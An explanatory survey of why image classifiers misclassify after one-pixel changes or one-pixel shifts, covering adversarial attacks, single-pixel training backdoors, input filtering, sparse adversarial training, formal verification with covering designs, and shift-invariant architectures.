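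An attack can fail even when the change spreads through the network. When Vargas and Su moved the altered pixel in a picture of a cat, the difference had almost vanished by the last layer and the label stayed correct. But in a picture of a horse, a one-pixel change spread at least as strongly as in the successful example, and the network still classified it correctly, although its confidence fell from 99 to 52 percent. In a picture of an airplane, a similar spread lowered the confidence only from 100 to 99 percent.

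On average, the 682 failed attacks produced differences of about the same size in each layer as the 318 successful ones. However, the failed changes tended to be further from the centre of the image and to spread more evenly.

This is less surprising if we look at how the last layer chooses a label. Let $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ be the change in the values that enter that layer. A wrong label overtakes the right one when

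$$(\mathbf{w}_{\text{wrong}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{right}})^{T}\,\Delta\mathbf{h} \;>\; z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ stands for each label's weights and $z$ for its original score. The left side is how far the change pushes towards the wrong label, and the right side is the correct label's original lead. A propagation map shows only the size of $\Delta\mathbf{h}$. A large change that raises both scores equally leaves the label alone.

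*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) gives separate evidence that the direction of a change affects how much it grows. It compares random noise with changes designed to cause an error, scaled to the same size. The designed changes grew faster through the layers. In the network's third stage, the random changes shrank while the designed ones grew sharply, and near the end the designed changes lined up closely with the direction that the final block stretches most. These changes covered the whole picture, so the result may not apply exactly to single pixels.

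### Neighbouring pixels

Vargas and Su also tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images on the ResNet and on LeNet, an older and much smaller convolutional network. For each successful attack, they applied the same change to one of the eight adjacent pixels, and separately to a pixel chosen at random from the whole image.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
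| Original attack, percent of images | 59 | 33 |
| Same change on an adjacent pixel, percent of successes | 33.1 | 31.3 |
| Same change on a random pixel, percent of successes | 4.9 | 3.1 |

Moving the change to an adjacent pixel worked about seven times as often as moving it to a random one on LeNet, and about ten times as often on the ResNet, but it still failed about two times in three.

Vargas and Su conclude that the weak point is a receptive field rather than a pixel. Overlap between windows makes this plausible. With 3 × 3 filters, each pixel falls in nine windows. Two pixels side by side share six of them, and diagonal neighbours share four. But a shared window applies a different weight to each pixel, so changing one may not have the same effect as changing the other. Neighbouring pixels also tend to show the same part of an object, which could produce the same pattern. The similar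 rates on two very different networks fit either explanation.

They also suggest that the altered pixel may work by changing which parts of the picture matter most to the network's answer, but they do not test this.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Another possible explanation is that the lead on the right side of the inequality was small. Su and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable images may already have been close to a decision boundary. The horse and the airplane fit this explanation better than it appears from their confidence figures. If only two labels matter, a confidence of 99 percent means a lead of about 4.6 and 52 percent means a lead of 0.1, so the horse's lead fell by about 4.5. An airplane that lost the same amount from a lead of 9.1 would go from 99.99 to 99 percent. The same loss of lead could therefore change confidence by very different amounts because one image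 started further from the boundary.

The success rates also fit this explanation, since one-pixel attacks worked less often on the clean CIFAR-10 images, where the networks were more confident. Su and colleagues also found that an image that could take one wrong label could often take several, which suggests that it lay near several boundaries. A strong change can move an image far past a nearby boundary, so the dog photograph could have started near the boundaries even though it received each wrong label with 100 percent confidence.

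But these images seem to be close to a boundary in a few directions and far from it in most others. When Vargas and Su took images they already knew to be vulnerable and moved the successful change to a random pixel, it failed at least 95 percent of the time. Neither study measured the distance to the boundary, so it is still uncertain how much of the vulnerability that distance explains.

How close an image is to another class also depends on how we limit the change. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue that almost every image is close to every class under an L0 limit, which restricts only the number of inputs changed. Their argument treats the network as a function made of linear pieces. A network with ten labels produces ten scores, and adjusting ten inputs gives ten unknowns to match any ten scores the network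 can produce. The adjustments may have to be large, but changing the same ten inputs repeatedly doesn't raise the L0 count. Adjusting an eleventh input helps the search get past points where it would otherwise get stuck between two linear pieces.

In a test on a small network for MNIST digits, researchers could make the network classify a "7" as any other digit by changing the same 11 pixels in different ways. They found no set of 10 pixels that worked for every digit.

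The same geometry may explain why a second pixel helps so much. Suppose 20 flat boundaries divide the space of images into $2^{20}$ regions, or about a million, and each input pushes towards a random side of each boundary. To reach a chosen region by changing one input, an attacker needs an input whose 20 pushes all go the right way, and finding one takes more than $2^{20}$ inputs. An attacker who changes two inputs can also vary their proportions, and can reach about 35 percent of the regions with only 250 inputs to choose from. The share rises quickly as more inputs become available.

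Shamir and colleagues let inputs take any value, however large, but a colour value must stay between 0 and 255. Their theory therefore explains why changing a few pixels is enough to cause an error better than it explains why changing a single pixel is often enough.

### Many tiny changes or one large one

The best-known account of these errors concerns the opposite kind of change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a unit that adds up its weighted inputs. If an attacker moves every input by a small amount $\epsilon$, each in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by

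$$\mathbf{w}^{T}\boldsymbol{\eta} = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\,\bar{w}\,n.$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ is the list of changes, $n$ is the number of inputs, and $\bar{w}$ is the average size of a weight. As the picture gets larger, the limit on each change stays the same, but the total effect grows with $n$. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to happen in them too.

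A purely linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 percent. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white raised it to 99 percent. A similar attack made a convolutional network misclassify 87 percent of CIFAR-10 images, with an average confidence of 97 percent in the wrong labels.

Su and colleagues reply that the accumulation of small changes across many pixels "might not be necessary" to explain why images are so sensitive, since changing one pixel can be enough. They are right that errors can arise in other ways, but this doesn't rule out accumulation as the explanation when many pixels each change slightly. In a linear model, the effect of any change is the sum of $w_i\delta_i$ over all the inputs, which can be large because of thousands of small terms or a few big ones.

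In a linear model, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one level moves the weighted sum by 3,072 times the average weight. Changing one pixel of average weight by 123 levels in each colour, as in Su and colleagues' attacks on AllConv, moves it by only 369 times the average weight. To have the same effect as the one-level change, the pixel's weights would have to be about eight times the average. In a 224 × 224 photograph, matching a one-level change to every value would take weights about 200 times the average, even with the largest possible change to the pixel. This helps to explain why one-pixel errors are rarer in large images.

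A real network is only roughly linear. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a bound on how far the effect of a one-pixel change can differ from the linear prediction:

$$\left|h(v) - \langle g_i, v\rangle\right| \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}$$

Here $h(v)$ is the change in the correct label's lead when pixel $i$ changes by $v$, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1. $\langle g_i, v\rangle$ is the linear prediction of that change from the gradient $g_i$, $C$ is the number of colour channels, and $\lambda_i$ is a bound on how much the network curves. A one-pixel change can therefore succeed because the gradient is large at that pixel, because the network curves, or for both reasons.

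Curvature is a problem for the linear account even when the changes are small. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traces the straight line from an image to its altered version and finds every point where the network switches from one linear piece to another. Goodfellow and colleagues assume that both images lie on the same piece, but the line crossed many pieces, more than lines in random directions did. This refutes the strict form of the assumption, though accumulation could still explain much of the effect if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports further experiments that support the linear account, but also points out that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable.

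### Single pixels in the training data

The networks in these attacks were trained on ordinary photographs, so they had not been trained to respond to the pixel that caused the error. A network can also learn to rely on a single pixel if that pixel predicts the label in the training images.

Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018), in *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, chose one pixel position at random and set its blue value to zero in every training image of one class, such as "airplane", but not in the other classes. Accuracy during training looked normal. They then made the same change to test images of a second class to see whether the networks would mistake them for the first. The table gives the percentage of images from the second class that each network misclassified, for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs.

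| Network | CIFAR-10, normal | CIFAR-10, tampered | SVHN, normal | SVHN, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small three-layer network | 28.7 | 87.2 | 12.9 | 91.4 |
| AlexNet | 11.1 | 83.7 | 5.5 | 97.0 |
| VGG-16 | 5.3 | 90.1 | 3.7 | 98.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 23.8 | 42.4 | 3.6 | 40.9 |
| ResNet-18 adapted to small images | 4.7 | 74.1 | 3.9 | 89.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.6 | 60.7 | 2.6 | 68.1 |

The change affects one of an image's 3,072 colour values, yet it raised the error rate of every network. The figures count any wrong label, so they somewhat overstate how often the pixel produced the intended label. Preliminary tests on ImageNet suggested that larger images would need more altered pixels.

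A hidden trigger of this kind is called a backdoor. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) describes a more careful version, which places the pixel according to the network's sensitivity and often doesn't reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, marked every class instead of one. They wanted to let people publish images that would be useless for training a classifier without permission. For each class, they tried the eight corner colours of the colour cube at all 1,024 positions, and chose the combination with the highest value of

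$$\mathcal{G} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[d]}{\mathrm{Var}[d]},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the new colour and the original one. This favours a pixel that changes a lot, and by a similar amount, in every image of the class. The search took about 30 seconds and did not involve a network.

A ResNet-18 trained on the marked images was 15.56 percent accurate on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 94.01 percent after normal training. To check that the network had learned the marked pixels, Wu and colleagues moved the marks onto other training images at random. The network's answer matched the mark's class 72.43 percent of the time, compared with 9.82 percent for a normally trained network, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

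Larger networks did no better, and the accuracy of two small vision transformers fell from 87 and 89 percent to about 18 percent. These transformers could clearly detect a single pixel, but the result does not show how often a one-pixel attack would fool a transformer trained on normal images. The method also worked on 224 × 224 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, where ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 76 to 10 percent.

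Some kinds of data augmentation weakened the shortcut. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 16 to 62 percent. Adding RandAugment, which applies random distortions, raised it to 80 percent. Training against small changes to every pixel did not help, and accuracy was 11 percent. This training changed each colour value by at most 8 levels, which is too little to hide a pixel at full strength.

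A network that already recognises objects can still learn to rely on a single added pixel. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, trained a VGG-16 network on normal CIFAR-10 images, enlarged to 224 × 224, until it was almost 90 percent accurate. They then continued the training after adding to each image one pixel whose position and colour depended on the class. Afterwards, the network did little better than guessing on images without the pixel, and its accuracy was zero when the pixel belonged to another class.

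The network still relied on the pixel when only 90 percent of the training images contained it, and its accuracy on images without the pixel was about 70 percent, well below normal. Malhotra and colleagues reduced this reliance by replacing the first layer's learned filters with fixed edge detectors modelled on cells in the visual cortex. But accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from about 95 to 70 percent, partly because this version of the network worked without colour.

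People seem to learn differently from neural networks. In the *Feature blindness* experiments, participants classified objects by their shape or overall colour and struggled to use small local features that predicted the category just as well. They could not learn to sort the objects by the position of a patch or the colour of one segment, even when the experimenters pointed out that feature.

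## Preventing few-pixel errors and proving their absence

An altered pixel often differs sharply from its neighbours, so a simple protection is to filter such pixels out of every picture before it reaches the network. Another is to train the network on pictures with altered pixels. Both can stop many attacks, but neither guarantees protection against every harmful change. That guarantee requires a mathematical proof, which is so far practical only for small networks.

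### Filtering the input

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small window around it. Suppose a grey pixel with value 100 has eight neighbours of about the same shade, and an attacker changes it to white (255). The middle of the nine values is still about 100, so the filter removes the white pixel.

The filter also removes real detail. A bright line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a 3 × 3 window, so the filter erases it. In a 32 × 32 photograph, that line may be a deer's leg or a ship's mast.

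An attacker who knows about the filter can also work around it. Where an uneven edge leaves five dark pixels and four bright ones in a window, brightening one dark pixel gives the bright ones a majority and switches the filter's output from dark to bright. The attacker can find such places by running the usual search on the filter and the network together. An attacker who can change five pixels can change most of the pixels in a window anywhere in the picture.

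Pixel restoration tries to repair the damaged pixels and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Morshed and colleagues list one method that finds and denoises suspicious patches, which stopped 98.6 percent of one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. For another method, accelerated proximal gradient, they give a recovery accuracy of 98.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but its strength must be set by hand.

Their summary gives no accuracy on clean images for either method. Its claim that the patch method keeps clean images intact contradicts its warning that the method may alter legitimate features. It also doesn't specify whether the attackers could adapt to the defence. If they could not, these rates apply only to attackers who are unaware of it.

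JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds off fine detail in each block, which can weaken a lone bright pixel. Morshed and colleagues report that strong compression cut the success rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' attack to 12.5 percent, but added visible flaws to the picture. That attack changes every pixel slightly, and rounding removes faint changes much more easily than a pixel at full strength, so the figure is a poor guide to how well compression stops one-pixel attacks.

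### Training on few-pixel changes

Adversarial training attacks each batch of training images, then trains the network to label the attacked copies correctly. The attack runs at every training step, so it has to be fast. Differential evolution is too slow because it needs thousands of trials per image.

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, developed a faster attack that uses the network's gradients. It splits the change into two parts:

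$$\delta = p \odot m$$

The mask $m$ contains a one for each pixel that changes and a zero for every other pixel, $p$ holds the colour changes, and $\odot$ multiplies the two position by position. Gradients can't directly adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so the program gives each pixel a continuous score, uses gradients to adjust the scores, and sets the mask to one for the highest-scoring pixels. If the mask stops changing before the attack succeeds, the program starts again with random scores.

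Zhong and Liu trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 against changes to as many as 120 pixels, then tested them against changes to at most 20, about 2 percent of the image. They used two gradient attacks with full access to the weights and a black-box random search. Each attack ran for up to 10,000 steps, and an image counted as correct only if all three failed. Zhong and Liu ran the attacks afresh on each trained network, so the attacks could adapt to the defence.

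This training takes over five hours on CIFAR-10 because the attack needs 20 steps for every batch. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) reduced the time to 50 minutes with a one-step attack. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Clean images | Up to 20 pixels attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.9 | 0.0 |
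| Older few-pixel training (PGD₀ with TRADES) | 90.0 | 4.5 |
| Zhong and Liu, basic version (sAT) | 84.5 | 36.2 |
| Zhong and Liu, balanced version (sTRADES) | 89.8 | 61.7 |
| Zhong and colleagues, one-step version | 82.5 | 63.0 |

The balanced version trains the network to label the clean copy of an image correctly and to give similar answers for the clean and attacked copies. Its clean accuracy is about four points lower than with ordinary training. The one-step version lowers clean accuracy by another seven points and raises accuracy under attack by only 1.3 points, so its main advantage is speed.

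Shorter training time matters more for larger images. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, Zhong and Liu's basic version took 325 hours to train on one graphics processor, and the one-step method cut that to 44 hours. The basic version was 86.2 percent accurate on clean images and 61.2 percent accurate when an attacker could change 200 pixels.

Reducing the attack used in training to one step does not work. Zhong and colleagues trained a network this way that was 77.5 percent accurate on clean images and 90.4 percent accurate under the one-step attack, but its accuracy was zero under the full test. The network had learned to withstand the weak attack, which chose the wrong pixels. Making the attack's colour changes fainter did not expose the problem.

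Zhong and colleagues also found that tiny adjustments to the weights could greatly change the training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. They steadied it by mixing the losses on clean and attacked images and by training on "soft" labels, which spread some probability over the other classes instead of giving it all to one.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

Failed searches can make a trained network look much safer than it is. The older network in the table was 61.1 percent accurate under the attack used in its training, but only 4.5 percent under the combined test. Zhong and Liu's basic version kept about 75 percent accuracy under their gradient attacks, but the random search lowered it to 36.2 percent.

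The 61.7 percent for their balanced version is therefore an upper limit on its true accuracy under 20-pixel changes. There are about $5 \times 10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 pixels from a CIFAR-10 image, without counting the possible colours, and a better attack may find harmful changes that these three missed.

### Proving that no single pixel can change the label

A proof puts a limit on the effect of every permitted change, including those that nobody has tried. This is easiest for a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixels. The correct label's margin over another label $j$ is the difference between their scores:

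$$m_j(x) = z_y - z_j = \sum_i a_i x_i + b$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct label's score, $a_i$ is the difference between the two labels' weights for pixel $i$, and $b$ is a constant. In a greyscale picture with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the most that pixel $i$ alone can lower the margin is

$$c_i = \begin{cases} a_i x_i & \text{if } a_i \ge 0 \text{ (turn the pixel black)} \\ |a_i|(1 - x_i) & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ (turn it white)} \end{cases}$$

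In a colour image, $c_i$ is the sum of the largest drops in the margin that changes to pixel $i$'s red, green and blue values can each cause. No one-pixel change can alter the label if its margin over each other label exceeds the largest $c_i$ for that margin.

Take a picture with three pixels, (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), and the correct label "cat". Suppose the margin over "dog" is

$$3x_1 + 2x_2 - 4x_3 + 1 = 4.0.$$

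Turning the first pixel black lowers this margin by 2.4, turning the second black lowers it by 1.0, and turning the third white lowers it by 3.6, so no single change can remove the lead of 4.0. If the margin over "truck" is $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 + 1 = 2.2$, one pixel can lower it by at most 0.9. The label therefore stays "cat" after any one-pixel change, of any shade.

Two changed pixels can still alter the prediction, because changing the first and third together lowers the margin over "dog" by 6.0, to −2.0. For a budget of $t$ pixels, the test compares the original margin with the sum of the $t$ largest drops that single pixels can cause.

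### Linear bounds for a network

A verifier, which is a program that searches for proofs, can bound the output of each nonlinear unit in a network between two straight lines. For example, suppose a unit replaces negative sums with zero, and its sum $s$ can lie anywhere between −10 and 20. Its output is never below $s$ and never above $\tfrac{2}{3}(s + 10)$. The verifier works backwards through the layers, combining these bounds into a linear expression in the pixels that never exceeds the true margin. If this expression stays positive after subtracting the largest falls that the permitted pixel changes can cause, none of those changes can alter the network's label.

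The lines leave gaps, however. When $s$ is zero, the unit's output is also zero, but the upper line allows values up to 6.7. These gaps build up over the layers and can make the bound negative even when the label is safe, so a negative bound is inconclusive.

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) tested this approach on 100 images per network, with one pixel allowed to change. On a fully connected network for MNIST digits, 97 of the images were safe, and the bound proved this for 94 of them. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, 61 were safe, and the bound proved this for none of them.

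An exact verifier had identified those 61 images among the 70 that the network classified correctly. The other nine, or 13 percent, could be misclassified after a one-pixel change. That rate is lower than Su and colleagues' success rates on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but they attacked different, more accurate networks.

Exact verification is practical for one pixel because the program can handle each position separately. When only one pixel can vary, the sums inside the network cover narrower ranges and the gaps shrink. If the bound still fails, the program can use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a slower method that describes each unit exactly and either finds an error or proves that none exists.

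### Covering designs

The number of separate problems grows quickly with the number of pixels that may change. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, 306,936 pairs of pixels and about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ sets of five. At 10,000 proofs per second, checking every set of five would take nearly eight years for a single image.

Proving that a set of pixels is safe also proves that every smaller set inside it is safe. If no recolouring of pixels 1, 2 and 3 can change the label, then no recolouring of just 1 and 2 can either. A covering design is a collection of larger sets, called blocks, chosen so that every set of a given smaller size lies inside at least one block.

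Consider an image with seven pixels and a budget of two. It has 21 pairs, and these seven blocks contain all of them:

$$\{1,2,3\},\ \{1,4,5\},\ \{1,6,7\},\ \{2,4,6\},\ \{2,5,7\},\ \{3,4,7\},\ \{3,5,6\}$$

Pixels 4 and 7, for example, are both in the sixth block. Seven proofs can therefore replace 21. Each proof is harder, since it may have to let three pixels vary instead of two, and it can fail even when all three pairs in the block are safe. If it fails, the verifier needs to check only those three pairs.

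### From Calzone to FocusBranch

Calzone (2023) uses covering designs to verify networks exactly. It first tries random pixel sets of different sizes to estimate how often a proof succeeds and how long it takes. It then picks the block sizes with the shortest expected total time, splits any block whose proof fails, and uses MILP for the smallest sets that remain. Calzone could handle five pixels, taking a few hours on the hardest cases, whereas MILP alone was already impractical for three.

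*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoVerD, which has more designs to choose from because it allows blocks of different sizes. In one example, 292,561 blocks cover all $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ sets of four pixels in a 28 × 28 image. CoVerD compares designs by predicting their block sizes, without constructing each one.

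Both programs let every pixel in a block vary at once. For a block of 100 pixels, the bound therefore subtracts 100 possible falls, even if the attacker can change only five pixels. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen improved CoVerD by subtracting only the five largest falls.

They justified this with a result about convex sets, which contain every point on the straight line between any two of their members. The pictures within a pixel budget do not form such a set. Halfway between a picture with one pixel brightened and a picture with a different pixel brightened is one in which both have changed. Adding all such intermediate pictures gives the convex hull, which for greyscale images consists of the pictures with

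$$\sum_i d_i \le t, \qquad 0 \le d_i \le 1,$$

where $d_i$ is how far pixel $i$ has moved towards black or white, as a fraction of the distance available. A linear expression has the same minimum over the hull as over the original set, and subtracting the $t$ largest falls gives that minimum exactly. In a small worked example with three inputs, two of which could change, this raised the lower bound on the output from −1 to 0.05, enough to prove that it never became negative. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, the tighter bound made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times faster.

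Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, removed the need for all the altered pixels to be in one block. Their program can require only some of them to come from a chosen set and let the rest be anywhere. For a budget of five, it might check every change that includes pixel 300 and up to four others. One successful proof covers about 15.5 billion sets of five. If the proof fails, it can fix a second pixel and try again with each of the 783 possibilities. It can also split sets with covering designs, and it tests a sample of cases first to choose the fastest plan.

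With a budget of five pixels, FocusBranch proved 87.2 percent of the candidate images safe on fully connected networks and 85.9 percent on convolutional ones. CoVerD with the convex-hull bound, the strongest competitor, proved 42.5 and 61.4 percent safe. Both programs had 30 minutes per image. FocusBranch's successful proofs averaged 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones. With six pixels, its overall success rate fell to 57 percent.

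The candidates exclude images for which an attack had already found an error. If we count all the images each network classified correctly, FocusBranch proved about 61 percent safe from five-pixel changes, the attack had found errors for 30 percent, and 9 percent were undecided.

These results come from small networks and simple pictures. Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, 12 of them with fewer than 5,000 units, and the five-pixel rates cover only handwritten digits and greyscale pictures of clothing. They tested only ten CIFAR-10 images, on one network, allowing changes to at most three pixels. FocusBranch proved four of the five candidate images safe.

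Changing how the classifier works allows a different kind of guarantee. Deng and colleagues describe methods that blank out random pixels in many copies of a picture, classify each copy and take a majority vote. If each copy keeps one pixel in 20, any particular pixel appears in about 5 percent of the copies, so changing it can switch at most about 5 percent of the votes. If the winning label leads by more than 10 percentage points, changing a single pixel cannot change the result. However, the classifier has to run many times for every picture.

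## Errors caused by moving an image one pixel

Moving a whole picture by one pixel alters far more than five pixels in most photographs, so a proof that recolouring any five pixels can't change a label doesn't apply. Such a shift can also happen without an attacker, such as when a camera turns very slightly or a program crops a photograph one column further to the right.

Researchers simulate one-pixel shifts in two ways. In a circular shift, the pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other, which keeps all the information but creates a seam that real photographs don't have. In a crop shift, researchers crop the image from a larger photograph and then move the crop window, so one column of pixels disappears and a new one enters on the opposite side. This is closer to what happens when a camera moves.

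### How often the label changes

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss tested six convolutional networks on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. They moved each photograph by one pixel, without searching for a shift that would cause an error, and counted how often the most probable label changed.

In one test, the researchers cut a random square out of the photograph and moved the square diagonally by one pixel. In another, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it in a black 224 × 224 frame, and moved it one pixel within the frame. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed for five of the networks, which came from two software libraries.

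| Network | Library | Crop moved | Picture moved in black frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2 | 18 |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1 | 20 |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14 | 29 |
| DenseNet-121 | PyTorch | 6.8 | 19 |

The two ResNet-50 networks share a design but have quite different rates, so the details of training must matter too. Azulay and Weiss also checked whether the label changes came only from near ties between two labels. In the PyTorch networks, the probability of the original label changed by about 4 percentage points on average in the crop test and by 6 to 9 points in the black-frame test. These averages include all the images whose label stayed the same.

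### Why the position of the sampling grid matters

A convolutional layer uses the same filters everywhere, so when the image moves by one pixel, the feature map moves by one position. Many networks, including ResNet-50, end by averaging each feature map over all positions, and moving the map does not change its average. The label can still change because most networks also have subsampling layers, which shrink the feature map by keeping only some of its values, such as every second one.

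Consider a row of eight values. Max pooling in pairs keeps the larger value of each pair:

$$[0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1] \to [0,1,0,1]$$

After a circular shift of one step to the left, every pair contains a 1:

$$[0,1,1,0,0,1,1,0] \to [1,1,1,1]$$

The pattern is the same, but the average output has doubled from 0.5 to 1.

This example comes from Zhang's *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019), which splits max pooling into two steps. The first step takes the larger value of each pair of neighbours, including overlapping pairs and the pair formed by the two ends of the row. For the original row, this gives [0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1]. Shifting the input moves these values along without changing them. The second step keeps every second value, which gives [0,1,0,1] when starting from the first value and [1,1,1,1] when starting from the second. A one-pixel shift switches the layer's output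 from one of these to the other.

This error is called aliasing. It occurs when samples are too far apart to capture a fast-changing pattern, and it also makes wheels appear to spin backwards in films. To avoid it, a layer must take at least two samples per cycle of the fastest variation in its input.

In the example, a shift of two steps would not change the result, because the layer would keep the same values. But each further layer that halves the feature map doubles the smallest safe shift. After five such layers, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are certain to leave the result unchanged. For InceptionResNetV2, which Azulay and Weiss also tested, a safe shift must be a multiple of 60 pixels in each direction, so only one in 3,600 possible shifts is safe.

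Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the values inside the networks. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5 percent of the time when the classifier used values from early layers, and more often when it used values from deeper layers. A small CIFAR-10 network without any subsampling gave the same answer wherever they placed the picture, and was about 80 percent accurate, similar to an ordinary version. Removing subsampling would require too much computation for most large networks. Zhang estimates that it would increase the computation in the later layers of a VGG network by a factor of 4 to 256.

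### Why training on shifted pictures is not enough

ImageNet networks usually train on random crops, which slightly vary the positions of objects. Azulay and Weiss argue that this makes a network insensitive to shifts only in pictures similar to its training images. Photographers tend to centre their subjects. For example, nearly all of ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers are close-ups with the dog's face in the middle.

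One test measured how closely each of 1,000 cropped photographs resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted label of the photographs that most resembled their neighbours, but it changed the label of those that least resembled them almost 30 percent of the time. Networks also tend to be less confident about unusual photographs, so some of these may have been close to a decision boundary. However, similarity to the training images seemed to predict label changes better than confidence did.

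Training on more varied positions and sizes helped mainly within the range that the training covered. This may explain why the rates were so high in the black frame, where the objects were much smaller than usual.

### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang's remedy is to blur the feature map just before subsampling. In the example, each value in the row [0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1] becomes a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4:

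$$[0.5,\ 0.75,\ 1,\ 0.75,\ 0.5,\ 0.75,\ 1,\ 0.75]$$

Keeping every second value now gives either [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] or [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75]. The two rows still differ, but both average 0.75.

With a slightly wider blur, ResNet-50 gave two random crops of the same photograph the same label 91.3 percent of the time, up from 89.2 percent. For AlexNet, this figure rose from 78.2 to 82.5 percent. The blur also made ResNet-50 change its label 22 percent less often in the translation sequences of ImageNet-P, a benchmark of gradually changing pictures. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.2 to 77.0 percent, even though blurring removes detail. On small images, the widest blur Zhang tested made a VGG network about 12 percent slower.

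These are useful gains for a simple change, but most of the inconsistency remained. One reason is that the next nonlinear function can undo the benefit. If the next unit subtracts 0.8 from each value and replaces negative results with zero, the first row becomes [0, 0.2, 0, 0.2] and the second becomes all zeros, so their averages differ again. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small pictures in a larger frame, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15 percent of the time.

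### Networks that are exactly shift-invariant

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) introduces adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), in which the layer compares the sets of values it could keep and keeps the one with the largest sum of squares. In the example without blurring, the sums are 2 for [0,1,0,1] and 4 for [1,1,1,1], so the layer keeps [1,1,1,1] whether or not the input has moved. Later layers then receive the same values, apart from a possible shift, so nonlinear functions can't create a difference.

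A network with APS gives the same label after any circular shift by whole pixels, even before training. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) describes a version that learns from data which set to keep. Chaman and Dokmanić report no loss of accuracy from APS. Published ImageNet accuracies for ResNet-18 are 67.6 percent with APS, 69.1 percent with the learned version, and 69.7 percent for the ordinary network in Zhang's tests, but the training methods differed.

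The guarantee does not cover crop shifts, which bring in new pixels at the edge. Chaman and Dokmanić point out that the small differences these pixels introduce can grow from layer to layer and spread across the whole feature map, even in a network without subsampling.

### Newer networks and realistic shifts

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested newer networks by shifting the crop of an image by one pixel. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stayed inside every crop. The networks included ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, and two transformers: OpenCLIP, which learned from two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. They also tested AFC, a convolutional network designed to be exactly invariant to circular shifts.

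The table gives the percentage of images for which the result changed, first for a random one-pixel shift and then for the worst one. For the last column, Shifman and Weiss used the network's internal description of each picture to find the most similar of 1,300 other images from the same class, and checked whether a shift changed the match.

| Network | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Most similar image, worst shift |
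|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 53.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1 | 5.7 | 34.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 37.6 |
| AFC | 1.0 | 2.7 | 10.2 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 |

The last column is the basis for Shifman and Weiss's headline finding that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the network's description of about 40 percent of images. This test is very strict because several of 1,300 pictures of the same kind of object may be almost equally similar to the test image, so a tiny change can put a different one first. The labels were much more stable. DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L changed their labels less than half as often as ResNet-50, but OpenCLIP was no better than ResNet-50, so training on a huge collection of images doesn't reliably solve the problem.

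The last row shows Shifman and Weiss's remedy. A program scores every 140 × 140 crop of the picture using only the pixels in that crop, and sends the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same input. The score doesn't need to identify the object, and even a random formula works.

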